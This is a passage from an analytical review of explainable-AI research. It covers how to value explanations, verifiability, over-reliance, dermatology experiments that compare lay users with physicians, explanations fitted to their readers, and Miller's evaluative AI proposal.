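This has an awkward consequence for explainable AI. Software computes an explanation from the case and the model's prediction, so an ideal agent who already has both can learn nothing from it. Guo and colleagues prove that its payoff stays exactly the same. An explanation can therefore help only people who fail to use everything in front of them. That surely describes most people, but it means that the value of an explanation depends on what they are failing to use. The framework has three measures of value:

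- The theoretical value is R(X) − R(∅), where X is everything that people could see about the case. This is the most that anyone could gain by telling cases apart, and it is the same for every explanation method.
- The human-complementary value is R(X) − R(H), where H stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. R(H) is what the ideal agent would earn if it saw only those decisions. The difference is the part of the possible gain that people are not already getting.
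- The behavioural value is the average payoff of people who receive the explanation minus that of people who do not. Measuring it requires an experiment.

A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants. It earns $1,000 on each loan that the borrower repays, loses $3,000 on each default and gets nothing from a refusal.

| Group | Repay | Default | Profit if the lender approves them all |
|---|---|---|---|
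| 60 with no missed payments | 57 | 3 | $48,000 |
| 20 with missed payments and a hospital stay on file | 18 | 2 | $12,000 |
| 20 with missed payments and no hospital stay | 5 | 15 | −$40,000 |

Without any information, the best policy is to lend to everyone, which earns $20,000, or $200 per applicant. With the full files, the best policy is to refuse only the last group, which earns $600 per applicant. The theoretical value of the files is the difference, $400 per applicant.

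Suppose the model's inputs include missed payments but not hospital stays. It marks 40 people as high risk, and the loan officers refuse them all. The officers' decisions earn $480 per applicant. An ideal agent who saw only those decisions would earn no more, since lending to all 40 would lose $28,000. The human-complementary value is therefore $600 − $480 = $120.

Now the officers are also given the explanation that recent missed payments raised the risk. If this prompts them to look up why people missed payments, and they find and approve half of the hospital cases, the lender earns another $6,000. The behavioural value is then $60 per applicant, half of what was available. But if the explanation only makes them doubt the model, and they approve 20 of the 40 at random, the lender can expect to lose $14,000, a behavioural value of −$140 per applicant.

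The explanation contains nothing about hospital stays, so it is useful only if it makes officers read the file. Guo and colleagues call this contextual value, and they call the value of the information in an explanation itself independent value.

They then reanalysed two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. LIME heatmaps, which highlight the words that mattered most to the model, raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). People had plenty of room to improve, because their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive. The effects of four types of explanation ranged from −2 to +1 points. Almost none of these explanations held information about the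 right answer that people were not already using.

Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted the failure of the sentiment explanations. That is plausible, but they made the calculation after the results were known, and for only two tasks. In the hotel task, heatmaps that highlighted random words raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), although random highlights carry no information about the review or the model. The intervals overlap too much to tell whether the real heatmaps were any better. Much of the gain may have come from participants reading more closely, or putting more trust in a model that was more accurate than they were.

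Their last case is a simplified audit. They trained two networks on online comments, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. The auditor, a language model (Qwen3-14B) standing in for a human, had to work out whether a given network had learned from toxic comments. The explanations listed one to five of the most important internal features found by a sparse autoencoder. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the auditor used only a small part of it. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by 2 points with three and by 4 with five. Human auditors might use more or less of the information.

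The result about ideal agents also seems not to apply to the audit. Its proof assumes one fixed model, but the auditor does not know which model they are looking at. Features from inside the network can reveal something about its training that a comment and an output do not. If the result does not apply, explanations are more useful for auditing and finding faults than for decisions about single cases.

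### Answers that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that, for single decisions, explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the model's answer. Help here means complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Mazes are the model case. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This makes even a bad adviser useful. Fok imagines an AI that is right only 10% of the time at sorting images into 1,000 classes, with explanations that always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept its correct answers and do the rest unaided, reaching

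0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Most explanations do not allow this kind of check. Fok gives the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. A model that wrongly labels the review positive can highlight the praise, and the highlights look convincing. Highlighting does work when the question is where Einstein was born, if the source is reliable and the highlighted words say that he was born in Ulm. The method is the same, but only the second task lets a reader check the answer from the highlighted words. For a single decision, Fok considers it largely irrelevant whether an explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer, since a path through the maze is just as easy to check however the AI found it.

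A table in the paper lists 29 results from earlier studies, including the apartment-price experiment. The explanations allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people had also achieved it with just the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

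Guo and colleagues reject the claim, arguing that verifiability matters only to the extent that an explanation directly reveals the true state, and that an explanation can also help by drawing out information in the case. The hospital example works this way, since no officer can verify that an applicant will repay. The dispute is also partly about what counts as success. Fok's table lists the hotel-review experiment as a failure because people with explanations did not outperform the AI, while Guo and colleagues consider it a success because those people outperformed people without explanations. Fok's standard matters to a bank that could let the model decide alone, but the comparison by Guo and colleagues is more useful if the law requires a human decision.

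How much an explanation helps someone verify an AI's answer depends on the question. An applicant contesting a loan refusal can check whether she missed the March payment that the explanation cites. A loan officer predicting whether she will repay has no way to check the prediction in advance, because repayment depends partly on chance. Checking an explanation can also rule out the AI's answer without settling the question. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have a solution. Similarly, an auditor who fails to find dangerous behaviour has not shown that there is none.

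When the task is to choose between options, a person needs information about the alternatives as well as the recommended option. Suppose a maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest one. Fok conjectures that showing the path to the recommended exit would not help much, but showing the shortest path to each of the three would.

### The cost of checking

People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

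A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Let b be the reward for a right answer, q the chance that the AI is wrong, and c the effort of checking, in the same units as b. Accepting the AI's answer earns (1 − q)b on average. Checking earns b − c, if it always leads to the right answer. So checking is worthwhile when

c < qb.

If the AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer pays 50 cents, checking the AI's answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort. An explanation changes what people do only if it lowers the effort of checking from above this limit to below it. It should make no difference when the task is easy, because people will check anyway, or when the explanation itself takes too much effort to follow.

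Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory with mazes that had four possible exits and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilots. The first study had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. Half saw only the AI's answer, and the other half also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

- On easy mazes (10 × 10), the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance.
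- On medium mazes (25 × 25), people who saw only the answer over-relied more than on easy ones. The researchers had predicted that the path would reduce this, but found no clear effect.
- On hard mazes (50 × 50), the path clearly reduced over-reliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy.

Further studies varied how easy the explanation was to check and how much people earned for correct answers. When the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied more than with highlights, and about as much as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more on harder mazes, and more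 for highlights than for words.

The results support the theory for mazes, where every answer is right or wrong and the explanations were perfect by design. It is less clear how far they extend to other tasks. The researchers had earlier preregistered two similar studies in which people answered questions from one paragraph of Wikipedia or from five, but stopped both early because the effect did not appear to be large. Their main explanation is that five paragraphs were not hard enough, since many people skimmed for key words, and they suggest that the medium mazes were also too easy. Both explanations may be true, but almost any null result could be blamed on an easy task. A stricter test would have to establish the difficulty in advance, for example by timing people who work without help.

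## How does a user's background change the effect of an explanation?

The same explanation may be easy for one person to check and impossible for another. The maze experiments did not need experts, because anyone can see a line run through a wall. Skin photographs are harder to judge. A caption saying that a mole has an irregular border helps only a reader who can tell whether the border is irregular and how much that matters.

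### Subject, AI and role

Users differ in at least three kinds of background: knowledge of the subject, knowledge of AI, and role. Designers often merge these by dividing users into experts and lay people. The rule that checking an AI's answer is worthwhile when c < qb suggests what each kind could change.

Knowledge of the subject mostly lowers c, the effort of checking. A loan officer who has read hundreds of files will quickly notice that a run of missed payments coincides with a hospital stay. Subject knowledge also affects how much detail an explanation needs. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) describes a 1983 BBC interview in which a reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman argued that a proper answer depended on what the reporter already knew.

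A person's knowledge of AI affects their estimate of q, the chance that the output is wrong, and how they read the explanation. Someone who knows how SHAP works will not treat the score for "credit in use" as a forecast of what paying off a card would do. Role affects b, the reward for a right answer, because a wrong refusal harms the applicant much more than the officer. Role also affects which question the person is asking.

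Users can have any combination of AI knowledge, subject knowledge and role. For example, a machine-learning engineer with a suspicious mole is a patient who knows a lot about AI but little about skin. Comparisons of "experts" with "non-experts" usually vary several kinds of background at once, which makes the results hard to interpret.

### Moles, rashes and four kinds of help

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on skin diagnosis run in 2024. *Nature Medicine* published them on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

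In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They answered every photograph twice, once with an AI's help and once without. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some people saw nothing else, while others also got a heat map from Grad-CAM, three similar photographs with the diagnosis that the AI had predicted, or a short text by the language model GPT-4V.

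With help, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each kind of help, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a language model's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

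The types of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly made people defer to the AI. Text explanations had the largest effect in both cases. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra loss from a text explanation, compared with a bare prediction, at 4.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 9.3), so its size is quite uncertain.

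In one case, the AI labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma and explained in text that one half of the mole did not match the other. That is a warning sign for melanoma, but harmless moles can have it too. Poor texts were also persuasive. Three dermatologists rated the explanations, and when the AI was right, people who saw low-rated texts gained about 12 points more than people who saw low-rated heat maps. In MIT's account of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

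Even so, people who saw the texts gained the most on average, although the overall differences between the four kinds of help were not statistically significant. If an AI is right with probability a, and people respond to it as they did here, a text beats a bare prediction when

4.8a > 6.5(1 − a),

which means when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time. But the calculation counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, which few doctors would accept. Most of the improvement in the experiment came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half of the photographs showed melanoma, so the gain there was only about one point.

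In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of rashes and other skin conditions and typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The analysis focused on four diseases, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. Without help, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy.

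Physicians gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from the texts (17.7 points), the reverse of the lay result. These averages match Zewe's report that clinicians performed best with only a prediction, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of the text. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) also notes that the difference is not significant. With only about 38 physicians for each kind of help, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

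The texts may also have helped physicians judge when their answers were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the texts and 0.08 without any AI. This could be valuable even if their first answers are no better, because a physician who recognizes that she might be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

### Does expertise explain the difference?

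The experiments gave lay people and physicians different explanations, so they do not quite show that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner", as Xu told MIT. The two groups also looked at different photographs, with predictions from different models. GPT-4V had instructions to follow a standard melanoma checklist when writing for lay people, and to address physicians as medical readers with basic knowledge of dermatology.

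The difference between the tasks matters even more. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gets the right answer, so accuracy directly measures over-reliance. When there are hundreds, a physician can reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and still fail to name the disease. The physicians were also right only 11.5% of the time alone, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and wrong advice may have influenced them without affecting their scores. Counting how often they typed in the AI's wrong diagnosis would be more informative.

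Some of the physicians' apparent resilience may also have been under-reliance. The AI was right about roughly 80% of the photographs of the four diseases, but with its help the physicians' first answer was right only about a third of the time, so copying the AI would have more than doubled their accuracy. Copying would have helped lay people much less, raising their accuracy from 75.8% to 83.3%. The physicians' caution might have been wise in a clinic, because the researchers had selected photographs to reach the roughly 80% accuracy, and on the full test set the model averaged only 48% across the four diseases.

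To separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call participants "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students (95% interval 0.4 to 13). Columbia DBMI concludes that resilience "scaled directly" with clinical experience.

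This is the best evidence in the study that knowledge of the subject matters, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because a student who distrusts the AI but cannot identify the rash counts as deferential under this definition. Physicians could have a smaller deferential share simply because they recognise more diseases. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate without help (65.8% against 72.5%). People count as deferential if they fail on the photographs that the AI got wrong, and those failures probably also lowered the unaided scores of people who answered alone first.

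Earlier research is also divided. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which medical knowledge protected people from an AI's mistakes and others in which it made little difference. They also discuss a study by Groh and colleagues in which help from an AI that was only 47% accurate widened the gap in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin. This suggests that physicians do sometimes adopt an AI's errors. Knowing the subject probably helps people reject bad advice, since they have something to compare it with, but how much it helps is still unclear. A cleaner test would give lay people, students and physicians the same photographs and texts, on a task that all of them do reasonably well without AI help.

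### What people know about AI, and what their job is

Researchers have paid less attention to users' knowledge of AI. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) found that few papers addressed users' different levels of AI literacy. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes a case study whose qualitative data hinted that people who were and weren't familiar with computing perceived the same explanations differently, especially in how understandable they found them and how much confidence they gained from them. It proposes testing this by giving the same explanation to different groups, such as the engineers and riders of self-driving cars. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites evidence that gender and education are linked to which explanations people prefer and how much they trust them, but says that understanding of these links is limited.

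These findings are about perceptions and preferences, so we can't tell from them whether knowing about AI leads to better decisions. Knowing about AI would probably help people avoid misreading SHAP scores. But it can also give them misplaced confidence, as it did for the practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study who trusted a method because its paper was recent.

A small study of job recommendations suggests that a user's role can matter more than their knowledge of AI. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, interviewed two job candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives. Each saw a recommendation explained by a diagram of the links between candidates and vacancies, a text that ChatGPT wrote from the diagram, and a bar chart of the most important items.

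The candidates wanted short texts with the salary and travel distance near the top, so they could reject unsuitable jobs quickly. Recruiters also preferred text, but one wanted a lot of it, to have more to say when persuading a candidate or a company. The company representatives preferred the diagram because they could follow it at a glance. Nobody found the bar chart useful, partly because its bars referred to vacancies and candidates they didn't know.

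The researchers had expected people who knew about AI to like the diagram, but a candidate who knew a lot about AI preferred the text, and the two company representatives, who had no strong background in AI, preferred the diagram. Schellingerhout and colleagues suggest that the preference depends on experience with charts. The study had only two people per role, so the preferences could easily be personal, and it did not measure whether anyone made better choices. The reasons for the preferences are more informative than the totals, since somebody who has to argue for a match would plausibly want more arguments.

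### Another method or other words?

A designer can adapt an explanation to its reader by choosing a different method, which gives the reader different information, or by presenting the same facts differently. With the first approach, a refused applicant might get a counterfactual and an auditor a set of global scores. The diagram and the text in the job study are examples of the second. Schellingerhout and colleagues note that separate explanations can fit each person more closely but make the system more complex. A single explanation is simpler, but it may contain facts that one party should not see, or omit what another party needs. For example, a high salary is a good reason for a candidate to consider a job, but the company learns nothing about the candidate from it, because anyone who took the job would get the same salary.

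*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, a system that automates the second approach. It turns the SHAP scores for one medical prediction into three texts, for a patient, a clinician and a data scientist. The system starts with a fixed record of the prediction, the patient's data, the scores and the kinds of claim that the text must not make. For each reader, one language model plans the order, tone and warnings, and a second writes the text. A third compares the text with the record and checks that it suits the reader and avoids claims about causes or treatment. A text that fails goes back for revision, at most twice. In a stroke case, the third model rejected a patient's text because it listed high blood pressure among the reasons for a positive prediction, although that feature had pushed the prediction towards negative.

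Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on 208 diabetes and stroke cases against 11 alternatives, including simple prompts that just named the intended reader. Three other language models ranked all the texts, placing XstrAI first for patients and clinicians but third for data scientists, behind two of the simple prompts. Their rankings mostly agreed for patients and data scientists. For clinicians, the correlations between rankings were only 0.23 to 0.33, so XstrAI's first place for that group is weaker evidence.

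Fifteen people also rated the texts, five for each type of reader. The "patients", who were people without a medical or technical background, gave the texts 4.2 for understandability, 3.5 for usefulness and 3.0 for trust on a five-point scale. Clinicians gave higher scores on all three. Nobody rated the competing texts or made any decisions, so these scores cannot show that XstrAI is better for people than a simple prompt.

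Rewriting for patients also changed the content. The texts left out the numbers by design, and they placed features that a patient could change, such as body mass index, an average of 0.6 places higher in the list. When another language model tried to tell from each text whether the features had raised or lowered the predicted risk, its answers matched the SHAP scores 70% of the time, compared with 99% for the simple prompts aimed at patients. Some of the mismatches may reflect vague wording rather than errors, but a patient who cannot tell whether a feature raised or lowered the risk has still missed the main point of the explanation.

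Rewriting an explanation cannot fix faults in the evidence behind it. The diabetes model was right about 68% of cases, on data where guessing would give about 50%, and clearer text does not correct its wrong predictions. Rewriting also cannot add facts that the model never used, such as the hospital stays in the loan example. Moving body mass index up the list creates a subtler problem. A patient will probably infer from its high position that losing weight would lower the predicted risk. XstrAI forbids lifestyle advice, but the order of the list may suggest it anyway. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that SHAP scores cannot reliably support such conclusions, even about the model's own output, so telling a patient what would change the prediction requires a different method.

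### Does a better fit only make explanations more persuasive?

An explanation that suits its reader is easier to believe, so fitting explanations to users might increase trust without improving judgement. Researchers can test this by recording how often people accept the AI's answer when it is right (r) and when it is wrong (w). An informative explanation should increase the gap r − w, while a merely persuasive one will raise r and w together.

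In the mole experiment, r and w can be calculated from accuracy because there were only two possible answers. Compared with showing the prediction alone, the text explanations raised acceptance of right predictions by 4.8 points and of wrong ones by 6.5, so the gap shrank by 1.7 points. Similar photographs raised the two figures by 2.3 and 2.4 points, and heat maps raised them by 0.9 and 0.7. Such small changes in the gap could be chance, and there is no sign that any of the explanations made lay people noticeably better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

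This supports the objection for lay readers, though the experiment did not compare fitted texts with unfitted ones. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, comes closer to testing fit. Its AI explains its diagnoses by pointing to the features dermatologists look for. In a study with 116 participants, the AI increased clinicians' trust and their confidence in their own diagnoses but did not improve their accuracy. However, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) report a gain in accuracy from a later study in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*.

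People's ratings and their results can also improve together. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes an experiment in which explanations raised the AI's helpfulness rating from 3.26 to 3.78 and the share of correct answers from 68% to 74%. But, as the title indicates, a high rating does not guarantee better decisions. Explanations can therefore still be fitted to users despite the objection, but the fit should not be judged by trust or satisfaction, which the XstrAI ratings measure.

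The way the researchers produced the skin texts probably made them more persuasive. They gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis, but no information about how the other model had reached it, and told it to list only reasons for the diagnosis that it was certain of. The texts therefore contained only reasons for the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. A physician may be able to supply reasons against it from memory, but most lay people cannot.

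Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but their evidence is mixed. Final accuracy was about the same whichever came first, for both physicians and lay people. Among physicians who got texts, seeing the AI's diagnosis first increased the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points, but with about 19 physicians per condition, that is only three or four people. Xu and colleagues also suggest that clinicians who disagree with the AI be shown similar cases or features that conflict with a diagnosis. The experiments could not test the value of conflicting evidence, because none of the four kinds of help included evidence against the AI's answer.

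## What is evaluative AI, and what is the argument for it?

Most decision aids that explain their answers give no evidence against them, as in the skin experiments. Evaluative AI is a proposal to provide evidence on both sides. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) introduces the idea with two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always recommends a decision, even when unsure, and then gives reasons for it. Prudence rarely offers an opinion, but asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise.

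Bluster stands for recommendation-driven support, where the decision aid gives an answer and may explain it. Prudence stands for hypothesis-driven support, where the person considers possible answers and the aid supplies evidence about each. When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence about software, because the audience was choosing between friends, one of whom had an unflattering name, and nobody had to do the extra work that Prudence's method involves.

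### What the user sees

Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions, with seven possible diagnoses taken from a public challenge held in 2018. The aid puts three of them in bold as likely: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). It does not say which of the three is most likely. The clinician picks one to examine, and the aid sorts the findings into two columns. For basal cell carcinoma they are:

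| Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|
| Location on the back | Asymmetric shape |
| Colour | Itchiness |
| Scarring | Recent change of colour |
| Occasional bleeding | |

The clinician can then pick melanoma and get the evidence for and against it. Miller's slides for a 2024 talk, *Explainable AI Is Dead! Long Live Explainable AI!*, include a second screen with the same seven findings arranged differently. The clinician, who may have information that the aid lacks, makes the final diagnosis.

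The screen is an illustration, with no model behind it. Miller admits that these three diagnoses would probably not appear on the same shortlist, because actinic keratosis is quite different from the other two. The screen also doesn't show how strong each piece of evidence is. Bleeding and itchiness get one line each, and a hurried reader might just count four lines against three. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), a working version for skin-cancer images, attaches a number to each piece of evidence, using a measure called weight of evidence.

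The case for building aids this way comes down to four claims:

1. A recommendation makes people fixate on one option and takes away their control over which options to examine.
2. Explaining the recommendation does not solve this, because the explanation supports only the recommended option.
3. Good decision-makers form hypotheses and look for evidence against them as well as for them.
4. Decision aids should therefore support that process.

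### Do recommendations cause fixation?

Some of the best evidence that a recommendation can replace a person's own judgement comes from research on cognitive forcing, designs that make people think before they see or accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people online photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and swap it for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

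Some participants worked alone. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation of how much carbohydrate it would save and how similar the flavour would be. When the AI was unsure, one version also showed its confidence. The rest got one of three forcing designs. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it.

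| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

People found the right ingredient in 49% of these meals by themselves, but in only 8% after seeing a wrong suggestion. Forcing recovered a little under half of the loss.

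However, forcing did not improve results overall. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so the reduction in over-reliance probably came with some increase in under-reliance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

Fixation is also only one possible explanation. Someone who copied the AI every time would have found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, well above what any group managed. Participants may have noticed that the AI was usually better than they were and decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, as in the maze experiments. Hiding the recommendation should help if people fixate, but people who are saving effort need evidence that is quick to check.

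Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, went further and removed the recommendation altogether in one of three experiments. People had to say which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question turned on a single fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up three times: once before any help, once with help and once afterwards. For people who improved, the score is the gain as a share of the possible gain, so going from 50% to 75% counts as

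(0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

| What the simulated AI gave | People | Gain with the AI's help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after the person's own answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The last column is the baseline, for questions where people were told only whether their answer was right. All three designs helped at the time, but people clearly learned more than in the baseline only when they got the explanation alone. A replication found the same. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people had to think about the explanation because there was no answer to copy.

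This is encouraging for evaluative AI, but it leaves the main question open. The AI was always right, so the experiments could not measure over-reliance. The three designs were also tested in separate experiments, each with its own baseline. When only one of the two meals contains avocado, telling participants that avocados are fatty nearly gives them the answer.

Miller describes cognitive forcing as Bluster pausing before speaking. The aid still ends up promoting one answer and offers nothing useful about the others. (He also says that forcing withholds the recommendation but provides the explanation. That fits the last of the three nutrition experiments, but Buçinca and colleagues withheld both.) With evaluative AI, the person decides which hypotheses to examine, and the aid gives evidence for and against each. Neither set of experiments tested this approach.

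### Do explanations support only the recommendation?

Miller mainly means contrastive explanations, which are explanations of why the answer is A rather than B. They include reasons for A and against B, but never reasons for B. The one-sided texts in the mole experiment are an even clearer example of this omission.

The claim is too strong for feature attributions. In the invented loan example, the negative score for *age of oldest account* is evidence against the high-risk prediction and, because there are only two possible outcomes, evidence for the other one. A list of SHAP scores for a yes-or-no decision therefore already shows the evidence for and against each outcome. Evaluative AI would mainly differ by leaving out the prediction.

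When there are seven possible diagnoses, a finding that counts against melanoma may favour any of the other six, and an explanation of the melanoma prediction does not show which. The argument for evaluative AI is therefore stronger for diagnosis, where there are many options, than for accepting or refusing a loan.

### How good decision-makers use hypotheses

The theory behind evaluative AI starts with abductive reasoning, which means forming hypotheses to explain an observation and judging how plausible they are. Miller describes it in five steps taken from the philosopher Charles Peirce. For example, a clinician notices something surprising, such as a lesion that has started to bleed. She thinks of conditions that could cause it, looks for findings that fit or conflict with each, and settles on the one that fits best. If something new turns up, she reconsiders.

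Explainable AI also prompts this kind of reasoning, but the surprising event is now the AI's diagnosis, and the hypotheses are about how the AI reached it. Miller wants decision aids to direct this reasoning back to the patient's symptoms and the conditions that might explain them.

Miller builds the framework on the Data/Frame theory, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed from studies of expert decision-makers. A frame is a working idea of what is going on, and the data are a person's observations and the inferences they draw from them. The frame guides which data people look for, and the data they find change the frame. Experts use intuition to pick out a few likely frames and then examine them one at a time. Good experts look for evidence both for and against a frame. Because intuition plays this role in expert decisions, Miller objects to designs that treat it as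 a source of error to suppress.

To show that looking for contrary evidence helps, Miller relies on a study of trainee anaesthetists. Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, observed them in simulated emergencies. She describes fixation error, where a doctor sticks to one diagnosis despite mounting evidence against it, and the opposite failure, "diagnostic vagabonding", where a doctor jumps between diagnoses without properly testing or treating any of them. Miller reports that trainees who fixated did poorly, that those who kept an open mind about all the options did not do much better, and that the best trainees quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

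The evidence base is small. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009), a later paper on the same subject, studied 39 trainees and one simulated patient with a breathing problem, according to a summary of the paper. Classifying how people behaved also cannot show that testing the diagnosis caused the better results, since more able trainees may have been better at both.

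Even at face value, the finding supports only the half of the proposal that shows people evidence against their leading hypothesis. It gives little reason to withhold a recommendation, because a recommendation could supply the quick first conclusion as long as the aid then listed the best evidence against it. A menu of three diagnoses, each with its own columns, might even encourage vagabonding.

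Other research raises doubts about whether good doctors diagnose by testing hypotheses. Miller defends intuition by citing a study by Coderre and colleagues, in which intuition did significantly better than hypothetico-deductive reasoning at diagnosing stomach and bowel problems. But hypothetico-deductive reasoning means forming a hypothesis and testing what follows from it, which is close to how people are meant to use evaluative AI.

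Wang, Yang and colleagues anticipated much of Miller's framework in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (2019). They argued that explanations should help people generate and test hypotheses, and they matched explanation methods to common errors of reasoning. For doctors who anchor on one diagnosis, for example, they proposed showing feature attributions for several diagnoses side by side. They also suggested an exercise in which doctors assume their diagnosis is wrong and work out why.

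Wang and colleagues reviewed research by Patel and colleagues on how doctors reason. Experts tended to start from the findings and work towards a diagnosis, while novices tended to start from a possible diagnosis and look for findings that matched. The novices' approach led to more errors, partly because they knew less and partly because they looked for confirmation. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend showing the findings before any diagnosis. On Miller's screen, the clinician picks a diagnosis first and then sees the evidence. The column of evidence against the diagnosis should help with confirmation bias, if people read it, but it can't replace missing knowledge. Miller also suggests a design in which the clinician selects the findings that seem important and the aid shows which hypotheses they support, which would suit the expert pattern better.

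Wang and colleagues also built an aid for intensive care and tested it with 14 clinicians, in sessions of about half an hour. Most did not want to see the AI's prediction until they had formed their own view. One said he wanted his own list of possible diagnoses first "instead of being influenced by system prediction". Another found the AI's predictions accurate for his first patient, looked at them first for his second, and got that diagnosis wrong. These are anecdotes, but they fit the claim that recommendations take control away from people. However, once the clinicians had a hypothesis, they wanted to see the AI's prediction so that they could consider alternatives, whereas Miller's aid may never give a recommendation.

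The last step of the argument, from how good decision-makers think to what an aid should do, also needs its own evidence. Experts who already look for contrary evidence may gain little when software provides it, and novices who don't look for it may ignore it. Experiments are needed to test whether the aid improves decisions, and a few now exist, including *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024).

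### Five kinds of support compared

Miller also judges evaluative AI against six criteria for good decision support, five of them drawn from a list of basic decision issues by Yates and Potworowski. A good aid should help people to:

- find options and narrow them down (options);
- identify what each option could lead to (possibilities);
- judge which outcomes are most likely (judgement);
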